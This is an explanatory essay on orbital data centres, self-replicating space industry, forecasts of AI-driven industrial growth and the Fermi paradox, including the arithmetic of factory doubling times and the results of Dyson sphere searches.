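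Current links between satellites are orders of magnitude too slow for training a large AI model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step. Forethought expects early orbital data centres to be used mainly for inference (answering users' requests), which splits easily into separate jobs.

### How much AI computing could be in orbit by 2030

Forethought does not expect orbital data centres to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but finds it credible that they could take much or even most of the new capacity during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts in 2031, after about 100 gigawatts of new data centres have been built on the ground. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are operating in orbit by the end of 2030. That would require more than 10,000 launches in a year, while US approvals allowed 145 Starship launches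 a year. The forecast assumes that AI does not transform the economy first, so it is of little use for the scenario in which superintelligent systems take over the engineering.

SpaceX still plans to build most of its near-term computing capacity on the ground. EconoTimes reported in November that Musk expected the company to add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on Earth in 2027, equal to that of nearly 67,000 AI1 satellites.

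A network of a million satellites would also need constant traffic control. SpaceX's current satellites dodge other objects more than 300,000 times a year. Forethought thinks better traffic management could handle the risk of a runaway cascade of collisions. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about collisions, interference with telescopes, and how satellites burning up affect the atmosphere. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX must still give the FCC a plan for disposing of satellites above 600 kilometres, where dead ones take longer to fall out of orbit.

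### The distance from a million satellites to a star

A million satellites at 150 kilowatts each would use

1,000,000 × 150,000 W = 1.5 × 10^11 W, or 150 gigawatts.

This is about 0.8 percent of the power humanity uses now. It would raise humanity's position on the Kardashev scale, by the formula based on Sagan's version, by about 0.0003. One millionth of the Sun's output, the share in Musk's June remark, is 3.8 × 10^20 watts:

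3.8 × 10^20 / 1.5 × 10^11 ≈ 2.5 billion times more.

The Sun's full output is a million times greater again.

Launching from Earth could not close much of this gap. Forethought's slow scenario needs 1,095 flights for 4 gigawatts, and at that rate the million satellites would take about 41,000 flights. If each satellite lasted five years, replacing them would take about 22 flights a day. Reaching a millionth of the Sun's output with the same hardware would take about 10^14 flights, and the satellites would have to leave Earth orbit to collect that much sunlight.

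Lunar material removes the supply problem. At Forethought's 41 kilograms per kilowatt, satellites for a millionth of the Sun's output would weigh 1.6 × 10^19 kilograms, about 0.02 percent of the Moon's mass. But a lunar factory with a fixed output could not reach that target. If it launched 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year, the top of Musk's range, and each lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 5,000 terawatts, about 1/76,000 of the target. If factory output doubled every year instead, and the satellites lasted long enough, the fleet would reach the target in about 18 years.

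## How far advanced AI would shorten the work

Factories that double every year exist only in calculations. Writers who expect superintelligence think AI systems would design and run them soon after overtaking human researchers. The argument runs in four steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research.
2. The systems that result far exceed human experts at nearly all cognitive work.
3. New technology arrives slowly mainly because expert labour is scarce.
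4. Space industry therefore follows within years.

Cotra expects technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after superhuman AI agents start inventing. She describes the earlier steps in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, where she guesses that within a couple of years AI systems will be able to carry on AI research without people, even if they do it badly. About three years after that, people would only slow the research down. The resulting systems could learn to run mines and chip factories from much less data than AI needs now. Automating production would then be mainly "a matter of rolling out AI to enough places" and making enough robots.

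Some evidence supports the claims about AI research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a test for whether automated research would keep accelerating. Suppose research effort doubles while the number of chips stays fixed. If this at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, the same chips can run at least twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the effort again. Estimates from past research suggest a good chance that algorithms would improve by more than this threshold, though they may improve by less.

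*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extrapolates from current trends to conclude that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. The research work that AI systems can do is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort is growing by less than 5 percent.

Even a tenfold speedup may be too slow for Cotra's forecast, since it would fit only twenty years of ordinary progress into two. Engineers have had a quantitative design for a self-replicating probe since 1980 and still can't build a replicator that starts from rock. Twenty more years of ordinary progress seem unlikely to produce one that also travels at nearly the speed of light. A year or two would be enough only if AI speeds up research by much more than ten times, or if the technology is easier than it looks.

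### How hard the technology is

In their Epoch AI essay, which gives their own views and not the organisation's, JS Denain and Anson Ho object that hardly anyone has studied how hard particular technologies are to develop. This matters unless AI can do more or less anything, because a nuclear weapon takes more work than an axe, whoever makes it. Forecasts of economic growth don't fill the gap, because knowing that an economy had grown a hundredfold wouldn't let anyone tell whether it had sent probes to the stars.

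They propose a method with three steps:

1. Pick one technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI systems can do, how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long those systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Their example of a technology is a self-replicating probe that launches its copies at a large fraction of light speed, but they leave the estimate to others. A rough outline for an easier probe shows what the estimate would involve. This probe would carry a 500-tonne replicator to Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed and brake with a magnetic sail. The workforce would be a million AI systems, each as able as a human expert working remotely and each running on one H100 chip. The chips would use only about 700 megawatts, so this much expert labour would be feasible early on.

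| Part of the job | What AI workers could speed up | What sets the shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| A factory that copies itself from asteroid rock | Choosing parts, designing machines, writing control software | Building the first factory and running several generations in a row |
| A magnetic sail 1,600 kilometres in radius | Designing the loop and the way it unfolds | Making the superconducting wire and testing a large loop in space |
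| A launcher | Design and control | Building the power supply |
| Electronics that survive the trip | Finding likely faults and designing around them | Ageing and radiation tests |
| The flight | Nothing, once the probe has left | 58 years |

To finish the estimate, someone would have to fill in the right-hand column with years and justify them. Only the flight has a firm number, which follows from the chosen speed.

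Denain and Ho defend the method against the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. They argue that human-level AI gives a useful lower bound. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, forecasters would at least learn what extra ability the forecast depends on. The only person Denain and Ho could think of who had published this kind of analysis was Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

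### An economy that makes its own workers

Today a new factory is of little use without people to run it, so the supply of workers limits how fast industry can grow. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages of growth that could follow as AI removes this limit. First, AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output perhaps tenfold. Then robot factories build more robot factories. Eventually, very small machines build things at speeds closer to those of living cells. Forethought expects this process to start later than the automation of AI research and to move more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but it would need years to make millions of robots.

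One of Forethought's two estimates of the first doubling time for robots is based on US manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half its physical capital. If all of those goods were new factories and machines, the sector would double in about two years, and better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night and does the work of six people, each paid $40,000 a year, so it earns back its cost in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would also require building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this and for cheap AI labour brings the estimate to about a year. For comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

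Forethought uses animals to estimate the shortest possible doubling time. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Denain and Ho accept that this proves physical things can double very fast, but they call it weak evidence about machines.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a firmer basis. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made, a method that goes back to von Neumann. He keeps existing production methods, replaces workers with $30,000 robots and rented computing, and adds further costs one at a time.

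| Costs included so far | Doubling time with round-the-clock shifts and normal downtime | Doubling time with no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Poorer ores and replacements for fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

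The economy could not start at this pace because today it makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machine tools that robot factories need. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

These estimates are for a complete industrial economy on Earth, which already has the full closure that a small replicator would have to achieve. So a doubling time of about a year for the whole economy is poor evidence that a 100-tonne seed could double in a year on the Moon.

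The difference also affects Binder's answer to people who expect some jobs to remain hard to automate. He argues that if one task in twenty still needs a person, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. On Mercury there would be no workers to do the remaining tasks, and an operator on Earth would wait 10 to 23 minutes to see the result of each command.

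Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but said very little about how likely it is. Binder acknowledges much of this, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

### A power system that doubles in weeks

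Binder also looked for the solar power system that could replace itself fastest if its builders weren't tied to present methods. The key quantity is the energy payback time, the time a system must run to generate the energy used to make it. The panel in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is a plastic film of about 100 grams per square metre with two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. Robots unroll the film on the ground and staple it down. The film only has to last a year, because the system will have doubled many times by then.

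A square metre takes 4.08 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts, averaged over day and night:

4,080,000 J / 40 W = 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Cables, converters, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line raise the payback time to 10.4 days.

The factories that make all this take energy to build as well. In a slow economy they repay it over decades. If the economy grows at a rate λ per day, however, the average machine is only 1/λ days old, so each day's output has to carry much more of the cost. Binder adds up the costs of 36 processes, from smelting aluminium to putting up pylons, and gets

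10.4λ + 154λ² = 1.

The solution is λ ≈ 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in making materials and building factories lengthen it to 16 days. The other versions of the design, with and without batteries or long transmission lines, double in 9 to 23 days.

This is a limit on how fast the power system could double, and the rest of the economy may take longer. In Binder's model of industry with known production methods, making energy free would shorten the fastest doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much but thinks making robots, vehicles and chips might.

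In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips could well be the main bottleneck because the chip industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long delays by building more capacity. Another reader suggested that older, coarser chips would be much easier to scale up. Nobody in the exchange had a detailed model of chip production, so the question remains open.

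Binder's design is also for Earth. Its panels are mostly plastic, and its batteries draw oxygen from the air. The Moon has very little carbon for making plastic, and neither the Moon nor Mercury has air. Collectors in orbit wouldn't need batteries for the night, and sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 45 times as strong as the round-the-clock average at a sunny site on Earth. The payback time could therefore be even shorter in space, but the panels would have to be made from different materials, and Binder doesn't estimate how fast that version could double.

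### Fifty-two doublings

The number of doublings needed is easy to work out. NASA's lunar seed weighs 100 tonnes, or 10^5 kilograms, and the thin-film swarm weighs 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms:

log₂(3.3 × 10^20 / 10^5) = log₂(3.3 × 10^15) ≈ 52.

At one doubling a year, the job takes 52 years. At one a month, it takes a little over four years, and at Binder's doubling time of 16 days, about two years and three months.

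The size of the job matters much less. The half-millimetre swarm is 500 times heavier than the thin one but needs only nine more doublings. Starting with a seed 1,000 times heavier would save ten doublings. The calculation treats machines and film as a single growing mass, so it would be somewhat off if factories made film much faster or slower than they copied themselves. It also assumes nearly complete closure throughout.

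The doubling time could shorten as production grows. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The next table starts with a doubling time of one year and halves it at different intervals until it reaches two weeks.

| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Time for 52 doublings |
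|---|---|
| 1 | under 4 years |
| 3 | 7 years |
| 5 | 11 years |
| It never halves | 52 years |

Learning on this scale would produce a swarm within about a decade of the first working seed. In the three-doubling case, the first six doublings bring the whole industry to only 6,400 tonnes but take four and a half of the seven years, so the schedule depends mostly on the early factories. However, the learning rates come from industries on Earth, and nobody knows whether they would hold through 52 doublings or apply on another world.

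### What intelligence cannot skip

All these times start from a seed that already works. Developing one comes first, and part of that work is waiting for physical things to happen. Suppose people would need T years, a fraction f of that time is unavoidable waiting, and AI speeds up everything else by a factor s. The project then takes

T × (f + (1 − f)/s).

If a fifth of a 100-year project is spent waiting, speeding up the rest a thousandfold still leaves about 20 years. If only 2 percent is waiting, the project would take about two years. Cotra's forecast can therefore be right only if almost none of the work consists of waiting, or if the project would have been fairly short even without the speed-up.

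Several kinds of waiting look hard to avoid:

- **Copying tests.** A fault that builds up over five generations takes five copying times to appear. With a one-year copying time that is five years, however many factories run side by side.
- **Travel.** A fuel-efficient direct flight to Mercury takes over three months, and a failed machine may need a replacement from Earth.
- **Heat.** However good the engineering, Mercury's surface can radiate only so much at a given temperature, which limits how fast machines can lift material off it.
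- **The first factories.** Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews could get this down to three to six months.

Adding more researchers doesn't remove these delays. In a discussion of the economics of AI published by Epoch AI, one speaker imagines sending more and more engineers to improve an assembly line. Progress speeds up at first, but there is a limit to what any number of engineers can achieve in five minutes.

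Simulation can replace some physical tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Space industry includes both kinds of work. Computers already predict orbits, radiator temperatures and circuit behaviour very well, but they are much less reliable at predicting how abrasive dust wears a bearing or where a weld will crack. A mining machine's lifetime depends on such details.

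Running many trials at once helps too. If 3,000 copies of a circuit run for a year without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that each circuit would average at least 1,000 years between random failures. But a seal that always wears out in its tenth year would pass the same test. Engineers look for such wear by heating parts to age them faster. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 degrees of warming, so 80 extra degrees would reproduce the aging of a 58-year flight to Proxima Centauri in about 12 weeks. However, heat can cause faults that would never occur on a cold flight, and a heated test can miss faults that cold causes. A growing industry would also generate a lot of evidence, since every new machine is another trial.

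In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, Cotra predicts that AI will be better than the best humans at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. She thinks that only one or two years later, AI systems could be running chip factories, making repairs and supplying raw materials without human labour.

In January 2026 she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that a "self-sufficient AI population", one that could keep copying itself if every human died, was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. This is in effect a forecast of full closure without people. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

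People who expect slower change think such stories always leave out obstacles. As Cotra describes their case to Wiblin, electricity, radio, computers and the internet all arrived without pushing growth in the leading economies above about 2 percent a year. Those who expect faster change reply that 2 percent is fast by historical standards, since growth was perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC.

I think the historical record is better evidence against a fixed ceiling on growth than for any particular new rate. No invention in that record could replace the workers needed to make more of it, so the effect of past inventions on growth is a weak guide to the effect of machines that could.

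### Cheap checks and expensive checks

In 2026, AI systems proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and computers checked several of the proofs line by line. This is strong evidence that AI can do original research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar claim about software engineering, also for work that is easy to check.

In both fields, a system can test ideas and discard those that fail for little more than the cost of computing. But to test a new way of refining lunar soil, engineers have to build the equipment and run it long enough to see whether it clogs or corrodes. The mathematical results are therefore much stronger evidence that AI can automate research on algorithms than that it could soon automate a mine.

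There is less evidence about physical work. In August 2026 Binder described robots that could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and compared an AI running a small shop to a child with a lemonade stand. He expects that a system able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, because remote work already includes real-time control and mechanical engineering. That may be right, since people have long done skilled physical work through remotely controlled arms. Such systems would be capable factory operators, but they would still need a production process that works.

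### The record of exploratory engineering

Nobody can test these machines yet, so the case for them depends largely on how well people have predicted past technologies from physics alone. Epoch AI gives two examples of successful predictions. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for a rocket's motion and calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen could bring a rocket to the speeds needed for space travel, while gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator, about 19 years before such satellites were in use.

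Denain and Ho acknowledge that they picked these examples to make their point, and that a list of every failed attempt might look far worse. One failure is the starship that the physicist Robert Bussard proposed in 1960, which would use a magnetic scoop to collect hydrogen from space as fuel. Later analyses found that the scoop would probably slow the ship more than the engine could push it, though that work led to the idea of magnetic sails for braking. Other proposals are still undecided, including Drexler's molecular machines and NASA's lunar factory, which have both gone more than 40 years without a working example.

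The two successes also involved simpler questions than replicators do. Tsiolkovsky's depended on whether a fuel's exhaust was fast enough, and Clarke's depended on the geometry of one orbit. A replicator has thousands of parts that must work together and make one another, and no single equation shows whether they will. The swarm's energy and mass budgets are more like Tsiolkovsky's problem, so calculations about them deserve more trust than estimates of how soon a factory could copy itself.

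Neither man's calculation gave a date. Clarke pictured crewed stations because 1940s electronics needed people to replace worn-out valves, but the transistor then made small automatic satellites possible. The last step of Denain and Ho's method is to estimate how long AI systems would take, and these two successes are no evidence that anyone can do that well.

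## What the absence of alien probes and Dyson spheres shows

Humans have no self-replicating probe to test, but other species may have been able to build one long ago. Many stars in the Milky Way are billions of years older than the Sun, so any older civilisations would have had plenty of time to send out probes or surround their stars with solar collectors. Astronomers have found no sign of either. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was, and the puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox.

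Four claims together predict that we should see something:

1. Replicating probes and Dyson spheres are feasible.
2. Many civilisations older than ours have arisen within reach of us.
3. At least one of them would have built such things.
4. We would have noticed.

We see no alien probes or Dyson spheres. This may be because advanced civilisations are very rare, in which case the absence is not evidence about how hard the machines are to build, because nobody was there to try. The absence counts against feasibility only if there were many such civilisations, and even then they might have died out, chosen to stay at home or hidden their work.

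Suppose that, if probes are feasible, we should expect an average of m civilisations to have reached us by now. If civilisations arise independently, the chance that none has reached us is e^(−m), which is about 1 in 22,000 for m = 10 and 90 percent for m = 0.1. If probes are impossible, that chance is 100 percent. The absence of probes is therefore very strong evidence against feasibility if m is 10 and almost no evidence if m is 0.1. The value of m depends heavily on how often life and intelligence arise, which is unrelated to the engineering of probes.

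### Hart and Tipler against Sagan and Newman

Michael Hart was apparently the first to publish the argument that aliens are not here and therefore do not exist, according to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016). His 1975 paper was about colonists and mentioned robots in only one sentence. In 1980 Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with self-replicating machines of human-level intelligence and concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

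Hart and Tipler both assumed that a civilisation could fill the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Hart thought this would take 650,000 to 2 million years at a tenth of light speed, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports that Tipler estimated roughly 200 million years at about the same speed.

Estimates of how long probes would take to cross the galaxy can vary widely depending on how long they spend at each stop. Crossing 100,000 light-years at a tenth of light speed takes a million years of travel, and hops of 10 light-years mean 10,000 stops. If each stop lasts 1,000 years, about the copying time of Freitas's probe, the crossing takes 11 million years in total. If each lasts 20,000 years, it takes about 200 million, which is still only around 2 percent of the galaxy's age.

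Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a sensible civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. They calculated that a single probe, multiplying exponentially, could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years. That is an extreme upper bound, since most of the galaxy's ordinary matter is hydrogen and helium inside stars, which a machine that mines asteroids could not use. But even much less uncontrolled replication would be reason enough not to build the probes.

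Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, sides with Tipler, who had conceded that probes might mutate but argued that engineers could build in limits on faulty copies. Wiley compares the risk of mutation with cancer. Exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, one for each star, while a human body undergoes about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a malignancy. The comparison assumes that copying a probe is no riskier than dividing a cell, and nobody knows whether that is true.

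The more general difficulty for Sagan and Newman is that caution has to be universal. If 99 civilisations in 100 refrain, the hundredth can still fill the galaxy. They made other suggestions too, which Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reviews:

- **Aliens left our solar system alone because intelligence was evolving here.** This requires a policy that holds across the galaxy, where messages take up to 100,000 years to arrive.
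- **Some civilisations built machines that hunt replicating probes.** A 2019 study by Duncan Forgan found that predators generally would not reduce the number of probes by much. Wiley gives one reason: the probes at the front are moving away as fast as they can, so the hunters never catch up.
- **Expansion works more like slow diffusion and leaves gaps.** Later simulations do produce large empty regions, though some of these depend on settlers being choosy about planets. A machine that can use any asteroid has less reason to be.

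On the Tipler side, the weak point is the number of civilisations. Wiley estimates how many probes should be in our solar system now by multiplying the number of societies that ever arose by the share that send probes, the missions each sends and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches. The lowest inputs give

100,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 100 probes,

and the highest give 100 billion. The 100,000 societies come from a survey of other people's guesses plus an allowance for colonies. If the true number is zero, no paradox remains.

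### Probes from other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far human probes could travel, then reversed the calculation to ask how many galaxies are close enough for probes launched in the past to have reached us by now.

| Launch date | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 galaxies | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 9.6 million | 16.7 million |
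| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 245 million | 388 million |

This weakens the idea that intelligent life is common and our galaxy happens to have none. It also makes theories in which civilisations destroy themselves harder to defend, because the destruction has to be reliable across millions of galaxies. The galaxy counts depend on probes surviving intergalactic dust and stopping at their destination. Hart and Tipler's argument about our own galaxy has less demanding versions of these requirements.

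Kipping's model of intergalactic spread deliberately leaves out the design of the probes. Each galaxy has the same small chance λ per year of starting an expansion, which moves outward in all directions at speed u and makes every galaxy it reaches unable to produce new observers. If the universe weren't expanding, the filled share after a time T would be 1 − e^(−X), with

X = λT + (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴,

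where n is the number of galaxies per unit volume. The fourth power appears because each front's volume grows as the cube of its age while new fronts keep starting.

The earliest reliably dated rocky planets formed about 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and Earth took another 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. Kipping's most cautious version therefore assumes that expansion could begin 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which leaves 6.5 billion years for it to spread. At a tenth of light speed, an expansion front travels about 200 megaparsecs in that time. With one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs, the second term is about 84,000 times λT, the share of galaxies that ever start an expansion. The universe is half full when X reaches 0.69, which happens if one galaxy in 120,000 starts an expansion. Kipping's full calculation gives one in 240,000, because galaxies used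 to be closer together.

| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Share of galaxies that must start an expansion to fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion |

Going from half full to 99.9 percent full takes only ten times as many starts. Kipping concludes that the rate must be extremely low, around 10^-20 per star per billion years, and calls this a fine-tuning problem.

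However, Kipping acknowledges a problem with treating our existence as evidence for that conclusion. Observers like us can only arise in places that no expansion has reached, so we would find ourselves in an empty region even if 99.9 percent of the universe were full. Some philosophers also argue that we should favour theories on which more observers exist. In Kipping's model, this favours a universe about 63 percent full, where civilisations arise often but still have room.

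The natural appearance of distant galaxies is separate evidence. If an expansion changed how galaxies look, we would see it before it arrived, because its light travels ahead of the front. It would be visible for a fraction 1 − u/c of its travel time to us, where u is the speed of the front and c is the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed, that fraction is 90 percent.

### Why an empty sky may be unsurprising

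In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord trace the paradox to a mistake in handling uncertainty. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of planets with life and the share of those where intelligence evolves. Most use a single best guess for each factor, which amounts to claiming complete certainty about it.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for all nine gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be 4 in 10^44. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, 21 percent of the galaxies come out empty. Several low values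 in the same draw are enough to make life very rare, and using only the averages leaves out that possibility.

The real uncertainty is far wider, mostly because nobody knows how likely life is to start. Sandberg and colleagues model the rate at which life starts as a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They then work out how different observations should change the odds.

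| Evidence taken into account | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisations around 1,000 nearby stars | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Before any evidence is considered, the estimated number of civilisations per galaxy has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. Someone can therefore expect a high number on average and still have no reason to be surprised by an empty galaxy.

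These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the silence should lower confidence that settlement is feasible. By Bayes' rule, a rise from 38 to 85 percent means that the observation had a probability of about 0.38/0.85, or 45 percent, in their model of settlement. If settlement were impossible, the same observation would be certain, so the silence should multiply the odds that settlement is feasible by about 0.45. Someone who was 90 percent confident beforehand should drop to about 80 percent, and someone at 50 percent to about 31. This reduction is real but much smaller than the paradox suggests. Sandberg and colleagues likewise find that the silence provides very little evidence about whether interstellar travel is possible and mainly raises the probability that life is rare.

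The result depends on the very wide uncertainty about the origin of life. It would change if biologists narrowed the early factors to within about seven powers of ten, for instance by finding that life had started independently on another planet. Until then, Kipping's tiny rate needs no special tuning, because it lies well within the range that this uncertainty allows.

### Our early date as evidence

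In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues proposed a model that uses the date of our appearance as evidence for expanding civilisations. It starts from the theory that intelligent life requires several very unlikely evolutionary steps. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time t grows roughly as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future. Humans, who appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, look remarkably early.

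Expanding civilisations would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. Once such civilisations have taken the available space, no new species can develop in it, so any species like ours has to appear before then. If they expand at close to light speed, we would see them only shortly before they arrived, which would explain why the sky looks empty. On this view, our early appearance is evidence that large-scale expansion is feasible and is already happening somewhere.

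The argument depends on premises that may be wrong. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the theory of hard steps in 2025. And if planets around small stars lose their air or water early, few civilisations arise late, so the time at which ours arose needs no explanation.

### How astronomers look for Dyson spheres

A partial Dyson sphere that covers a fraction γ of a star dims the star's visible light to 1 − γ of its normal level and re-emits the absorbed power as infrared waste heat. Ordinary stars are faint at those wavelengths, so even a covering fraction of 10 percent stands out.

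In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years) for this pattern. They combined distances and visible brightness from the European Gaia satellite with infrared measurements from the ground-based 2MASS survey and NASA's WISE telescope. They then compared each star that WISE had detected at 12 and 22 microns with 220,745 models of stars inside partial Dyson spheres.

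| Stage | Stars left |
|---|---|
| All stars in the sample | about 5 million |
| Detected at both 12 and 22 microns | about 320,000 |
| Close match to a model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula, as judged by a neural network | 5,732 |
| No signs of youth, variability or unreliable distances | 5,137 |
| Clear infrared signal | 368 |
| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

Of the last 361 stars rejected, 328 had light that blended with that of another object. The seven remaining candidates, labelled A to G, are all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. The Dyson spheres that best fit the data would cover 3 to 16 percent of their stars and have temperatures between 100 and 275 kelvin.

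Background galaxies were an obvious possible explanation for the candidates. WISE blurs a point of light at 12 microns into a spot about 6 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so it can't separate a star from a dusty galaxy almost directly behind it. Such alignments are rare, but the sample included 5 million stars. Circles 2 arcseconds in radius around that many stars cover nearly 5 square degrees of sky, so one or two suitable galaxies per square degree would be enough to produce seven false candidates.

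In 2024 Ren, Garrett and Siemion found radio sources near A, B and G, and proposed that each was a galaxy with a hot, dust-covered centre. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) presents sharper images of the source near G. The James Webb Space Telescope observed D and E in the summer of 2025. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues report a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. Each star provides about 80 percent of the light at 5.6 microns, but at 15 microns D provides about 2 percent and E about 10 percent, and the galaxies provide the rest. A sphere would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small to appear as a separate object.

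*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checked older images and data for nine candidates, including three labelled H, I and J. Together, the follow-ups leave the list like this:

| Candidate | Explanation so far |
|---|---|
| D, E | Background galaxies, confirmed by the Webb telescope |
| B, C | Strong evidence of a background object |
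| G | Radio source nearby, probably a galaxy |
| A | Suggestive evidence from a radio source |
| H, J | Marginal evidence |
| F, I | None yet |

The archival check had also found no obvious contamination for D and E, so F and I may well turn out the same way.

### What the searches can exclude

Searches have ruled out some very conspicuous possibilities. In the survey of 100,000 galaxies, none turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat, and only a few were consistent with more than 50 percent. An earlier Hephaistos paper set an upper limit of about 1 in 100,000 on the share of Milky Way stars with partial spheres of the kinds easiest to detect.

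Smaller projects could easily have escaped notice. The 2024 search looked for swarms that covered at least 10 percent of their star and had temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvin. A swarm covering 1 percent of its star would fall below that threshold, even though it would supply an enormous amount of power. The 5 million stars searched are about 0.002 percent of those in the galaxy. Some filters could also reject a real swarm, for example if its collectors were large enough to make the star flicker. Because unmaintained swarms destroy themselves quickly, a search is unlikely to find many abandoned ones.

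The evidence on probes is weaker still, because nobody has searched the Moon or the asteroids thoroughly for small machines. Nothing has visibly rebuilt our solar system, which counts against probes that multiply without limit but is only weak evidence against a few that arrived and went quiet.

### Ivliev's quiet expansion

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, connects this silence to a threshold at which AI systems can run, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet and launch interstellar probes. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold, and treats SpaceX's orbital data centres as an early step. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, describes Ivliev as an independent researcher with a doctorate in mathematical economics.

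He argues that past the threshold, sending backups to other stars takes so few resources that some civilisation would do it. It would probably send small probes carrying archives, instruments and perhaps genomes, with strict limits on copying. An AI managing risk would have little reason to build an empire or enclose stars. He infers from the absence of any such probes that no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever passed the threshold.

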